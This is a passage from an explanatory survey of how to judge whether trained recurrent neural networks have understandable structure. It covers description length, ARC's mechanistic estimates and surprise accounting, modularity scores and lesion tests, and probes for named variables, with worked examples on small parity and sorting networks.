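Lan and colleagues train networks from the start to minimise the two-part score, so the resulting network is itself the short program. Gradient descent cannot add or remove units, so they use a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 125,000 networks, repeatedly replaces the worse of two with a mutated copy of the better, and runs for 25,000 generations.

For n a's followed by n b's, the search found a network with one hidden unit, whose value goes up by 1 with every a and down by 1 with every b. In the training strings, n was at most 22, but Lan and colleagues could trace the value of every unit by hand and prove that the network's predictions are correct for every n, to within one part in a million.

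The objective was responsible for this result, since the same search produced different networks under other objectives. Minimising the error bits alone produced a network with 126 hidden units and 299 connections, which gave probability zero to symbols that occurred in the test strings. Minimising the program bits alone produced a network with no connections. Using a standard penalty on the size of the weights (L1) produced a network with six hidden units and more than twice the test error of the one-unit network, whose predictions were optimal.

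Searching for a short solution can also produce one that people would not have thought of. For strings with n a's, m b's and n + m c's, the search found a network that uses a single counter for both n and m, where one would expect a separate counter for each.

These networks show that short solutions exist and generalise, but not that ordinary training finds them. Lan and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs in 84 configurations on the same tasks, and none correctly predicted every predictable symbol in the test strings. The short program for the task would therefore describe those networks only approximately.

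Both approaches have been applied to binary addition. The network of Lan and colleagues adds the two digits to the carry and stores half of that sum, rounded down, as the next carry. MIPS also found a carry bit, in a network trained by gradient descent with no penalty on program length. This agreement suggests that networks can learn short programs without such a penalty, though the search for the smallest network also somewhat favored short programs.

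Even with the right objective, the search can miss the shortest description. Matching two kinds of brackets requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Lan and colleagues built a suitable network by hand after adding two building blocks to their language. It scored 147,804 bits, while the best network the search found scored 148,497 bits and made mistakes. A measured description length is therefore only an upper limit on the shortest possible length.

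### Explanations as estimates

In its January 2026 account of AlgZoo, ARC instead treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy (strictly, its loss) deduced from the weights rather than measured on sampled inputs. For a network that chooses among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis, but it is usually a poor one. ARC judges estimates in two ways.

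The simpler way is to compare squared error with the amount of computation, using random sampling as the baseline. If a network is 98.5% accurate, running it on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy with an average squared error of 0.985 × 0.015 / 10,000, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same computation. One estimate can be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or by retraining from other random starting points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling, given suitable advice about the network, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle.

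The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the checks that came out right for no apparent reason, with 1 bit for a check that had an even chance of coming out right. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation.

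The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE had an even chance, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, so the total of explanation and remaining surprise falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so joining them with an OR always gives TRUE. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise.

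Minimum description length would select the program "TRUE", which is the shortest one with the same outputs as this circuit but ignores the circuit itself. Surprise accounting instead keeps the circuit fixed and requires an explanation of why its particular gates produce this result.

ARC considers a network fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Under this criterion, a lookup table can be a good explanation, for instance of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, as long as no other explanation has less total surprise.

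Such an explanation need not be a proof. A proof about a network must allow for the worst case in every accidental interaction between its parts, so its guarantee becomes very weak in large networks. ARC instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation, and accepts that a later discovery may overturn the estimate.

### The ten-parameter network

The smallest network in ARC's case study, M(2,2), has two ReLU units. It takes two numbers, x0 and x1, and must output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two input weights, four recurrent weights, four output weights and no constants.

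In a version that ARC built by hand, the input weights are +1 and -1, and each unit has a recurrent weight of -1 from itself and +1 from the other unit. After the first number, the units hold ReLU(x0) and ReLU(-x0). After the second, they hold ReLU(x1 - x0) and ReLU(x0 - x1). Only one of these can be above zero, and which one depends on which number is smaller. The output weights use this to choose a position, and the choice is always right.

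The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less tidy, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. To explain this, ARC first rescales the units so that the input weights are exactly +1 and -1, which doesn't affect the outputs. It then considers the difference between the network's scores for the two positions. Because the network has only ReLU units and no constants, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge the difference is

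a0 x0 - a1 x1

with a0 and a1 both positive. The network is right if this has the same sign as x0 - x1.

In four of the wedges, only one unit is active at the end, and knowing which of a0 and a1 is larger is enough to show the sign is right. The other two wedges contain the line x0 = x1, where the correct answer changes. In those wedges, the network's dividing line is in the right place only if a0 and a1 are equal. In the trained network, they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

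The error rate can be calculated from geometry. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The network is wrong only in the two thin slices between its dividing line and the correct one. Together, the slices cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of a full circle, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

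ARC's tally of the surprise is as follows:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the units | 0 |
| Check the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Check which of a0 and a1 is larger in the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Check that a0 and a1 agree to 1 part in 2,048 in the two middle wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Surprise that remains | about 0 |
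| Total | about 40 |

The four bits for the outer wedges look unnecessary. Where only one unit is active, the ratio of a0 to a1 is the size of one of the recurrent weights, and the count already includes the bits for comparing all four weights with 1. A stricter count would give about 36 bits.

The more serious difficulty is choosing what to compare the total with. ARC considers it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimisation, since making a0 and a1 nearly equal probably required optimisation, but ARC does not measure this separately. The weights set an upper limit of 320 bits, at 32 bits each. The claim to understand this network fully is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about training as well as on the arithmetic.

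### The 32-parameter network

M(4,3) has four units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Checking its linear regions one at a time would still be possible, but ARC doesn't consider that an adequate explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer sequences the checks would soon take more bits than the weights. The analysis instead uses approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one calculation can cover several regions.

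This gave two estimates of the accuracy, one of which uses more symmetries and takes less computation. ARC reports roughly matching the efficiency of sampling, but is less sure than for M(2,2) that its understanding is complete. The analysis also led to a hand-built network of the same kind that is 99.99% accurate.

The hand-built network is better at the task than the trained one, which is wrong on 1.5% of inputs, but it is a worse description of the trained network because it doesn't reproduce those mistakes. The same applies to a short program that always finds the second-largest number. If the mistakes follow no simpler rule, correcting the program's output to match the trained network's takes about 0.13 bits per input on average. After about 8,000 inputs, the corrections take more than the 1,024 bits needed to store all 32 weights, so the weights become the shorter description. Whether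 the two-part score makes M(4,3) look structured can therefore depend on how many inputs the data includes.

For larger trained networks such as the 432-parameter M(16,10), ARC has no estimate that competes with sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports beating sampling on wide feed-forward networks with random weights, although ARC acknowledges that the methods it used break down as the networks get deeper. Random networks are easier because, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, they contain no "structure" that one has to point out in an explanation. In this sense, structure is whatever one must know about the particular weights to make a good estimate.

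ARC's programme depends on two bets, which its executive director sets out in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which the director considers less likely than not. If the second bet is wrong, a network could have a short explanation that nobody can find.

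### Whether a short program describes the hidden states

Like the minimal automaton, a program that only matches a network's outputs describes what the network computes but not how. The rule "new parity = old parity XOR new bit" fits both two-unit parity networks. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same problem in a study of thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks.

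One remedy is to require the program to reproduce the hidden states as well. The parity rule alone can't do this, because in the first two-unit network an even count can mean either (0, 0) or (2, 1), depending on the last bit. On random input the count is even about half the time, so the rule leaves about 500 bits unexplained over 1,000 steps. A slightly longer program that also stores the last bit leaves none unexplained. For the second network, the program needs the last bit when the count is odd instead, so the two networks no longer have the same shortest program.

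MIPS partly does this. The variables in its programs encode the hidden states, and the update rules come from the network's own transitions, so a successful program describes how the network moves from one cluster of states to the next. The bit strings that name the clusters are less reliable evidence of structure, because MIPS chooses them to make the program as short as possible. The two programs for the sum of the last five numbers show that the same network can look tidy or untidy depending on the coordinates.

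A program with the right outputs may have variables that correspond to nothing in the network. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trained GRUs, LSTMs and transformers on tasks that depend on a hidden number, and looked for parts of the networks' activity that play the role of a simple program's variables. The match was very close, approximate or absent, depending on the architecture, its size and the task.

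Mechanistic estimates avoid this problem because they start from the weights, so the two parity networks would need separate explanations. But they estimate only one number, the accuracy, so an explanation can omit any feature of the hidden states that does not affect accuracy, even a large and obvious one.

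## Division into modules

The binary-addition program that MIPS found is easy to follow partly because a reader can check the rule for the carry bit without thinking about the output bit. A network meets the modules criterion if its units, or subspaces of its hidden state, form parts that can be understood separately in a similar way.

The case for this criterion is that people understand most mechanisms by their parts. They study a part on its own, remove it to see what fails, or reuse it elsewhere. None of this works if every unit depends on every other unit.

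Dividing a network into modules can also give a shorter description than a single automaton would. Suppose a network reads ten streams of bits at once and reports the parity of each. The minimal automaton needs 2^10 = 1,024 states, one for each combination of parities. Ten separate two-state machines describe the same behaviour.

Researchers can also apply the criterion without listing variables in advance. A search for a running count can find only a running count, but grouping units by their connections may reveal a division that nobody expected.

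### Two parity networks side by side

Two copies of the two-unit parity network form a four-unit network in which units 1 and 2 read stream A, units 3 and 4 read stream B, and each pair has its own output. The first two rows of the recurrent matrix W are (1, -2, 0, 0) and the last two are (0, 0, 1, -2), so nothing connects the pairs.

The most common score for such a division is Newman's Q, which comes from network science. It is the share of connection strength that lies inside modules, minus the share one would expect if each unit kept its total strength but connected at random:

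Q = (1/T) × sum of (A_ij - k_i k_j / T) over all i and j in the same module

Here A_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, k_i is the total strength of unit i's connections, and T is the sum of all entries of A. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, obtain A from the recurrent weights by adding the sizes of the weights in both directions between each pair of units and setting the diagonal to zero.

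In the four-unit network, the weights between units 1 and 2 are -2 and 1, so their connection has strength 3. The same is true of units 3 and 4. Each unit therefore has k = 3, and T is 12. All the strength lies inside the two pairs. Each pair has half of the total, so the expected share is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and

Q = 1 - 1/2 = 1/2

The highest possible Q for a division into two modules is 0.5. With g equal modules and no connections between them, Q is 1 - 1/g.

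Tomoda and colleagues also compute Q from activity, with A_ij as the size of the correlation between the activities of units i and j. This score depends on the inputs as well as the network. If the two streams are independent random bits, units 1 and 2 have a correlation of about 0.82, as do units 3 and 4, and the correlations between the pairs are zero, so Q is again 1/2. If both streams carry the same bits, the two pairs become correlated and Q for the same division drops to about -0.19, although no weight has changed.

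*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses another score, the normalised cut. This is the strength of the connections leaving each module divided by the total connection strength at its units, summed over all modules. Lower values are better. Finding the division with the lowest cut is computationally hard, so Filan and colleagues approximate it by spectral clustering. This method gives each unit a few coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connection strengths, and then groups the units by k-means. In the four-unit network, units 1 and 2 get identical coordinates because nothing connects them to the other pair.

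A lesion test measures how a group of units affects the outputs by setting their activity to zero for the whole input and checking which tasks fail. Silencing units 3 and 4 makes the network get the parity of stream B wrong but doesn't affect its output for stream A.

| Measure | What it uses | Modules {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Modules {1, 3} and {2, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q on weights | Recurrent weights | 1/2 | -1/2 |
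| Q on activity, independent streams | Correlations between units | 1/2 | -1/2 |
| Normalised cut | Recurrent weights | 0 | 2 |
| Lesion of either module | Outputs | One output fails | Both outputs fail |

Lesions also show that the two units of the original parity network form a single module, since neither computes parity without the other. With unit 1 silenced, unit 2 never becomes active and the output is always 0. With unit 2 silenced, unit 1 still adds up the ones, but the output is their running total, which is wrong from the second 1 onwards.

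After three ones, the second lesion leaves the network in the state (3, 0), which the intact network never reaches. Some of the damage from a lesion can therefore come from the unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the silenced part. Lesions can also understate a part's importance, because silencing it may do little harm if the network has a spare copy.

### Rescaling a unit changes Q

Rescaling a ReLU unit and compensating elsewhere leaves the network's function unchanged but can change Q. Suppose one multiplies everything coming into unit 1 by 10 and divides everything going out by 10. Its input weight rises from 1 to 10, and its weight from unit 2 goes from -2 to -20. Its weight to unit 2 and its readout weight both fall from 1 to 0.1. Its self-weight stays at 1 because it is both incoming and outgoing.

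The connection between units 1 and 2 now has strength 20 + 0.1 = 20.1, while the connection between the other pair still has strength 3. The first module has 87% of the total strength, so the expected share inside modules rises to about 0.77, and Q falls from 0.5 to 0.23. With 100 in place of 10, Q falls to 0.03.

The normalised cut stays at zero here because there are no connections between the modules to rescale. When there are such connections, rescaling can change the cut too. Filan and colleagues met this problem when training networks for a low cut, since training could lower it by rescaling units without making the network "any more modular in any real sense". To prevent this, they fix the size of each unit's incoming weights after every training step, one layer at a time.

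That remedy does not carry over directly to a recurrent network, where the weights leaving one unit are the weights entering another, so correcting one unit's weights changes the next unit's. A simple alternative for small networks is to divide each unit's value by the largest value it takes on any reached state. Both versions of the four-unit network then have the same weights, and Q is 1/2 for both. Correlations do not need this correction because they do not depend on scale. The weights of tanh networks do not need it either, because rescaling a tanh unit changes the function the network computes.

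### Comparison with shuffled weights

A score must be compared with a baseline, since any uneven set of weights will have some division that looks better than chance. Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the same weights but removes their learned arrangement.

In the four-unit network, half of the 16 entries of W are zero. There are 12,870 ways to place eight zeros, and only three of them divide the units into two pairs with no connections between the pairs. Shuffling the entries would therefore produce such a division about once in 4,300 times.

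Filan and colleagues studied feedforward networks, and their results were much less clear-cut. In one experiment they trained five networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits, and then pruned 90% of the weights. With 12 modules, the average normalised cut was 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffled copies, and each network had a lower cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies. But the cut divided by the number of modules is roughly the share of a module's connection strength that goes outside it, and this was 74% for the trained networks and 77% for the shuffled ones. The learned arrangement is real, but the modules are too strongly connected to one another to study separately.

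Two further experiments suggest that modularity comes from what a network learns. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more modular than shuffled versions of themselves. When Filan and colleagues made the random set small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) were more modular than their shuffled versions. In the other experiment, each image contained two digits side by side. The gap in modularity between trained and shuffled networks was several times larger when the task was to add the digits, which allows the network to process each half separately, than when both digits were always the same.

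The choice of regularisation could reverse the result. After training with an L1 penalty and pruning, the networks had an average cut of 10.1, while their shuffled copies had 2.7. A low cut alone can therefore reflect the distribution of the weights more than their arrangement.

### Whether different measures find the same modules

The four-unit network gives the same modules under every measure in the table, as long as the streams are independent. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether trained networks do so too. They trained 249 feedforward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to recognise digits, and grouped the units of each layer by maximising Q. What varied was the definition of similarity between two units. They used four definitions, each with and without normalisation:

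- the activities of the two units vary together across inputs;
- the two units respond to the same small changes in an input;
- small changes in the two units affect the network's last layer in the same way;
- the effect of one unit on the training loss depends on the value of the other.

The first two definitions concern what drives a unit (upstream, in Lange and colleagues' terms), and the last two concern what it affects (downstream). The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Untrained networks showed the same split, and training reduced it only slightly.

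A claim that two units belong to the same module is incomplete unless it specifies whether they share inputs or effects. This distinction is harder to draw in a recurrent network, because a unit's activity at one step depends on activity at earlier steps and affects activity at later ones.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularisation, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. Q apparently rose because dropout made units near-copies of each other. Near-copies form tight clusters under any definition of similarity, but they duplicate one function instead of performing different ones.

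A stricter approach is to test what a candidate module can do alone. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained feedforward networks on five calculations with binary numbers, such as a + b and a². They silenced each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected. Then, for each calculation, they kept roughly the quarter of the weights that mattered most and silenced the rest. In networks trained with an L1 penalty, the remaining weights still performed their own calculation well and the others worse. Shi et al. could also connect such groups of weights in new ways, without retraining, to rebuild a calculation that combines two others.

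The L1 penalty raised the median specialisation score in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.88, where a higher score means that a weight matters for fewer calculations. This is compatible with the poor L1 results of Filan and colleagues, because their cut shows only which units connect to which, while Shi and colleagues measure which outputs a weight affects.

### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

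The clearest modules in recurrent networks have come from training one network on many tasks. In an early experiment, researchers trained a network of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as remembering the direction of a stimulus or comparing two stimuli. An extra input told the network which task to perform. For each task, they measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli, and then grouped units whose variation followed a similar pattern across tasks.

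The network's units formed about 15 clusters, although the training did not require such a division. Most clusters served several related tasks. Silencing one cluster mainly impaired the "anti" tasks, in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Silencing another impaired decisions based on one of the two kinds of stimulus.

The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function. In a survey of 256 training configurations, more than 80% of the successful networks with ReLU, or with a smooth version of it called softplus, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, had only two clusters, the lowest number the method could return.

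Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated why the lesions had such selective effects. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks and split each task into periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. For each period they located the fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same while the input is constant. They found that tasks requiring the same operation often share the same mechanism. For example, several memory tasks used the same ring of fixed points, and the hidden state's position on the ring stored a direction.

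Driscoll and colleagues call such a shared pattern of dynamics a motif. Silencing one cluster of units harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In the intact network, the ring of fixed points turns when it is time to respond, so that the stored direction reaches the output. With the cluster silenced, the ring barely turned, although the network still processed the stimulus almost normally. Silencing the cluster for "anti" stimuli left the fixed points of the ordinary tasks nearly unchanged.

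This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because it connects the group of units to a particular operation. But it is limited to six example lesions in one network with 128 units, and the boundaries between clusters depend on a threshold that Driscoll and colleagues describe as arbitrary. For two of the lesions, they had to combine neighbouring clusters.

They also tested whether a network could reuse its parts. After training a network on some of the tasks, they froze all its weights and trained only the input that signals a new task. The new task was to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. Networks trained on just two tasks, one with the memory operation and one with the "anti" operation, learned the new task about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks trained without any task that used the "anti" operation learned it much more slowly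 or not at all.

A shortage of units does not seem to explain the sharing, since sharing also occurred in networks almost ten times as large and trained without noise. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the modules reflect the tasks, which researchers had built from a common set of operations. Consistent with this, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks become more modular when they learn several tasks than when they learn one. Modules in a multitask network are therefore weak evidence that a network trained on a single task, such as parity, will have them.

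Silencing a cluster tests whether it is necessary for a task, but not whether it is sufficient. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also tests sufficiency, by leaving only one cluster active. The four-unit network passes both tests, since each pair of units computes its parity while the other pair is silent. In the spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses as neurons do, a cluster's contribution to the same task could differ considerably between two kinds of stimulus.

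### Redrawing the connections

Another test determines whether a network needs distinct populations of units. It applies to networks whose recurrent matrix has low rank, so that a few numbers per unit determine all the connections. Each unit is then a point in a space with a few dimensions. Researchers fit a single Gaussian distribution to these points, draw a new set of units from it, and run the resulting network on the task. If the network still works, any clusters among the original units were unnecessary. If it fails, they repeat the procedure with a mixture of two or more Gaussians, which preserves the clusters but randomizes everything else.

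Networks could perform a range of tasks with a single cloud of units. They needed a small number of separate populations for tasks that required them to change quickly how they mapped inputs to outputs, such as reporting one of two features of a stimulus depending on a cue. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* also finds specialised single units in networks trained on tasks of this sort.

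Redrawing avoids one problem with lesions because it replaces units with others of the same statistical type instead of removing them. A population in this sense is not quite a module, though, because its members have similar patterns of connections but need not connect strongly to one another. Q computed on the weights could therefore be low even where the populations are indispensable.

### Training for modules

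If modules do not appear by themselves, one can train for them. Tomoda and colleagues used a memory task with two independent bits, each of which the network had to hold until a pulse changed it. This is close to the two-stream parity task. They divided 40 tanh units into two groups of 20 before training, and minimised

task error + a penalty on large weights + a penalty on mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. A second network estimated it and took 20 training steps for every step of the main network.

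All 20 runs learned the task, with and without the extra penalty. With the penalty, Q averaged 0.30 on activity and 0.11 on the recurrent weights, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two groups. In half the runs, the weights showed no clear modules. In the example Tomoda and colleagues analysed, one group handled both bits while the other produced little more than noise. The penalty was meant to make the groups divide the work, but this result also satisfies it because noise carries no information about the bits.

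Without the penalty, Q on activity was -0.02. This is weaker evidence against modules than it seems, because Tomoda and colleagues computed Q for two groups of units they had fixed in advance. An ordinary network would score about zero even if its units formed perfect modules, provided they were grouped differently. The better evidence is that most units in the ordinary networks responded to both bits.

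Tomoda and colleagues also observed that modules appeared in the activity before they appeared in the weights, and suggest that functional specialisation probably drives changes in the connections. But the penalty acts on activity directly and on weights only through their effect on activity, so the method would be expected to produce this order. *Growing Brains* instead used a training method that encourages short connections between units in a physical layout. Functional clusters and clusters of connected neighbours then emerged together, so the order seems to depend on what the training rewards.

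In a second task, a GRU had to separate two mixed signals. Without the penalty on large weights, Q on the weights fell from 0.09 to 0.01, while Q on activity stayed at 0.38. A network can thus keep the activity of two groups nearly independent even when its weights show almost no division.

### Modules that are not groups of units

The main objection to all these measures is that they sort units into groups, while a module may be a subspace of the hidden state that doesn't correspond to any group of units. Suppose a task involves two independent quantities, a and b, and one unit holds a + b while another holds a - b. Silencing either unit damages the readout of both quantities. Yet the network may process a and b separately, with a along the direction where the two units change together and b along the direction where they change oppositely.

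Correlations can be misleading here too. If a and b have equal variance, units that encode a + b and a - b are uncorrelated, so Q computed on activity would make the units look unrelated even though both depend on a and b.

Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks trained on the 15 tasks contain clusters similar to those in the other networks. The earlier method missed them because they are not aligned with single units. When units cannot be negative and training penalises high activity, a network that must keep two operations from interfering incurs the smallest penalty by giving them different units. It is therefore reasonable to look for groups of units in ReLU and softplus networks trained this way.

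The reply does not explain the results for the version of tanh that removes negative values. This function satisfies the condition too, but most networks that used it still had the minimum number of clusters. Non-negativity also does not guarantee separation in a particular network. A later section compares the criteria on a 16-unit network for the two-stream parity task.

Lange and colleagues defend clustering differently, arguing that the search for independent subspaces often reduces to clustering individual dimensions. They acknowledge exceptions, and the units holding a + b and a - b are a clear one, because no grouping of these two units recovers a and b. Clustering helps only after one has found the right directions, which may require rotating the hidden state.

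One can also directly compare the subspaces used for different tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. While the networks received the cue for a task, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which requires memory because it presents the options one after another, used a nearly perpendicular subspace. Counting clusters of units could have missed this division.

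Perpendicular activity does not by itself establish a module, because the most active directions may have little influence on the output, as in Qian and Pehlevan's memory networks. A test equivalent to a lesion is to remove the part of the hidden state in one subspace at every step and check that only performance on the expected task drops. In the example with a + b and a - b, removing the direction for a would leave the readout of b intact, whereas lesioning any single unit would disrupt it.

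## Match with variables that people name in advance

A researcher must think of a quantity before removing its direction from a hidden state. Many researchers start with variables that people name in advance, such as the parity so far or the brackets still open, and call a network structured to the extent that its hidden states match those variables.

The argument for this criterion is that people who want to predict or correct a network need quantities they already understand. An automaton with 1,024 states correctly describes a network that tracks ten parities, but it is little help to someone who doesn't know what state 417 stands for. The match is also easy to score, because the researcher knows the variable's true value on every input and can choose the inputs. If two variables usually rise together, as the number of ones and the length of the string do, the researcher can pick strings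 in which one changes without the other.

### Scoring a match

The oldest test is to correlate each unit's value with the variable. In the two-unit parity network, from the second bit onwards, random input bits produce the state (1, 0) half the time, and (0, 0) and (2, 1) a quarter of the time each. Unit 1 is always 1 when the parity is odd. When the parity is even, it is 0 or 2 equally often, which also averages 1, so its correlation with parity is 0. Unit 2 averages 0 when the parity is odd and 0.5 when it is even, so its correlation is about -0.58. Neither unit correlates strongly enough to be identified as a parity unit, but h1 - 2 h2 is always 1 when the parity is odd and 0 when it is even.

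Researchers can find such combinations with a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable from the whole hidden state while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the units plus a constant. A nonlinear probe, usually a small feedforward network, can find more kinds of relationships. For example, the rule "odd if h1 equals 1" gives parity from unit 1 alone, even though that unit has zero correlation with parity.

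Disentanglement scores set a stricter standard of one unit per variable. A common one, the mutual information gap, finds the two units that each carry the most information about a variable on their own, then divides the difference between those two amounts by the variable's entropy. A score of 1 means that one unit carries all the information about the variable and no other unit carries any on its own. For parity, unit 1 carries the full bit and unit 2 carries 0.31 bits, so the gap is 0.69.

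| Variable | Correlation with unit 1 | Correlation with unit 2 | Accuracy of best linear probe | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | -0.58 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Last bit | 0.71 | 0.58 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Previous parity and last bit both 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Unit 2 exactly equals the variable in the last row, which few people would think to list. The variable's information gap is still 0, because it can also be determined from unit 1. The scores therefore disagree even with only two units, so a claim that a network "represents" a variable means little unless we know which test was used.

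### Decoding the states of an automaton

The state of the minimal automaton is a natural variable to look for in a network that recognises a regular language. Michalenko and colleagues generated about 500 such languages at random, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and trained a network on 1,000 strings for each. They then trained probes, which they call decoders, to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state.

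Nonlinear decoders were no more accurate than linear ones. Neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Michalenko and colleagues made their coarser automata by repeatedly merging the pair of states, or "superstates", whose merger most improved the decoder's accuracy. A few mergers were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, the first mergers joined states that read the same run of letters at different places in the address.

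Merging automaton states into superstates makes decoding easier whatever the network does, and with one state left the accuracy is 100%. Michalenko and colleagues controlled for this by also merging states at random, which improved accuracy less. To check the transitions as well, they decoded the hidden state before each step, moved the automaton forward by one symbol, and checked whether the result fell in the same superstate as the decoded new hidden state.

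The superstates are harder to interpret than Michalenko and colleagues' term "abstraction" suggests. A network that had merged two states of a minimal automaton would misclassify some string, so either the networks made mistakes or the decoders missed a distinction that the networks kept. Mistakes by the networks seem more likely in many cases. The networks only had to pass an accuracy threshold, and even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly, as one would expect if some hidden states were nearly identical. The mismatch may therefore show where a network has not fully learned its language.

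More recent work tests for richer variables. For example, *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses one linear probe for each position in a stack of unclosed brackets to test whether a recurrent state holds the whole stack.

### Networks built to have readable variables

Instead of searching an ordinary network for readable variables, one can train a network to have them. In 2023, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, did this for models of animal behaviour. Their network has five hidden variables, and a separate small network updates each one. Every hidden variable, and every input to an update, passes through a noisy channel that multiplies it by m and adds noise of size σ. Training minimises

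prediction error + β × total cost of the channels

A channel incurs no penalty when m = 0 and σ = 1, because it then transmits only noise. Each variable the network stores, and each dependence of one variable on another, therefore adds to the penalty.

Miller and colleagues first tested the method on artificial agents whose variables they knew. The agents repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted. One agent kept a running value for each option and updated only the one it had just chosen. The trained network kept two channels open for its hidden variables, which closely tracked the agent's two values and followed the same rule about which one to update. A second agent tracked its average reward and its preference between the options. The network again learned two variables, and the preference correctly depended on the average reward but not the reverse.

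The networks then learned to predict the choices of 20 rats. With a small enough β, they did slightly better than the best model people had built for the same data, and about as well as an LSTM. But the number of variables depended on β. For one rat, a large β left a single variable that mixed seeking reward with repeating earlier choices, and smaller values gave two, then three. Miller and colleagues accept that the result is a hypothesis about the rat and may not be its real mechanism.

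To connect such variables to the brain, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, trained a network on the choices of mice, froze it, and then trained a readout to predict dopamine activity. The readout used the same variables that the network used to predict choices. This overlap is not very surprising, because the frozen network had learned to carry little other information. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* applies the method to 41 people learning a task with hidden structure, and finds a small set of variables that match that structure. That network was first trained on data simulated by a handcrafted model, so some of the agreement may come from that model.

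Behaviour alone is also compatible with more than one set of readable variables. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two automated methods on the same planning task. One kept an explicit balance between planning and habit and added a bias after unrewarded trials, while the other did neither.

Disentangled networks show that a network can have readable variables without losing much accuracy. But they are poor evidence about ordinary networks, which are not penalized for mixing variables across units.

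### Whether the probe learned the variable itself

A strong enough probe can compute a variable that the network never computed. For instance, if the hidden state preserved the whole input string, a nonlinear probe could compute the string's parity by itself, and its success would show only that the hidden state contained the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with probes that label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

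| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

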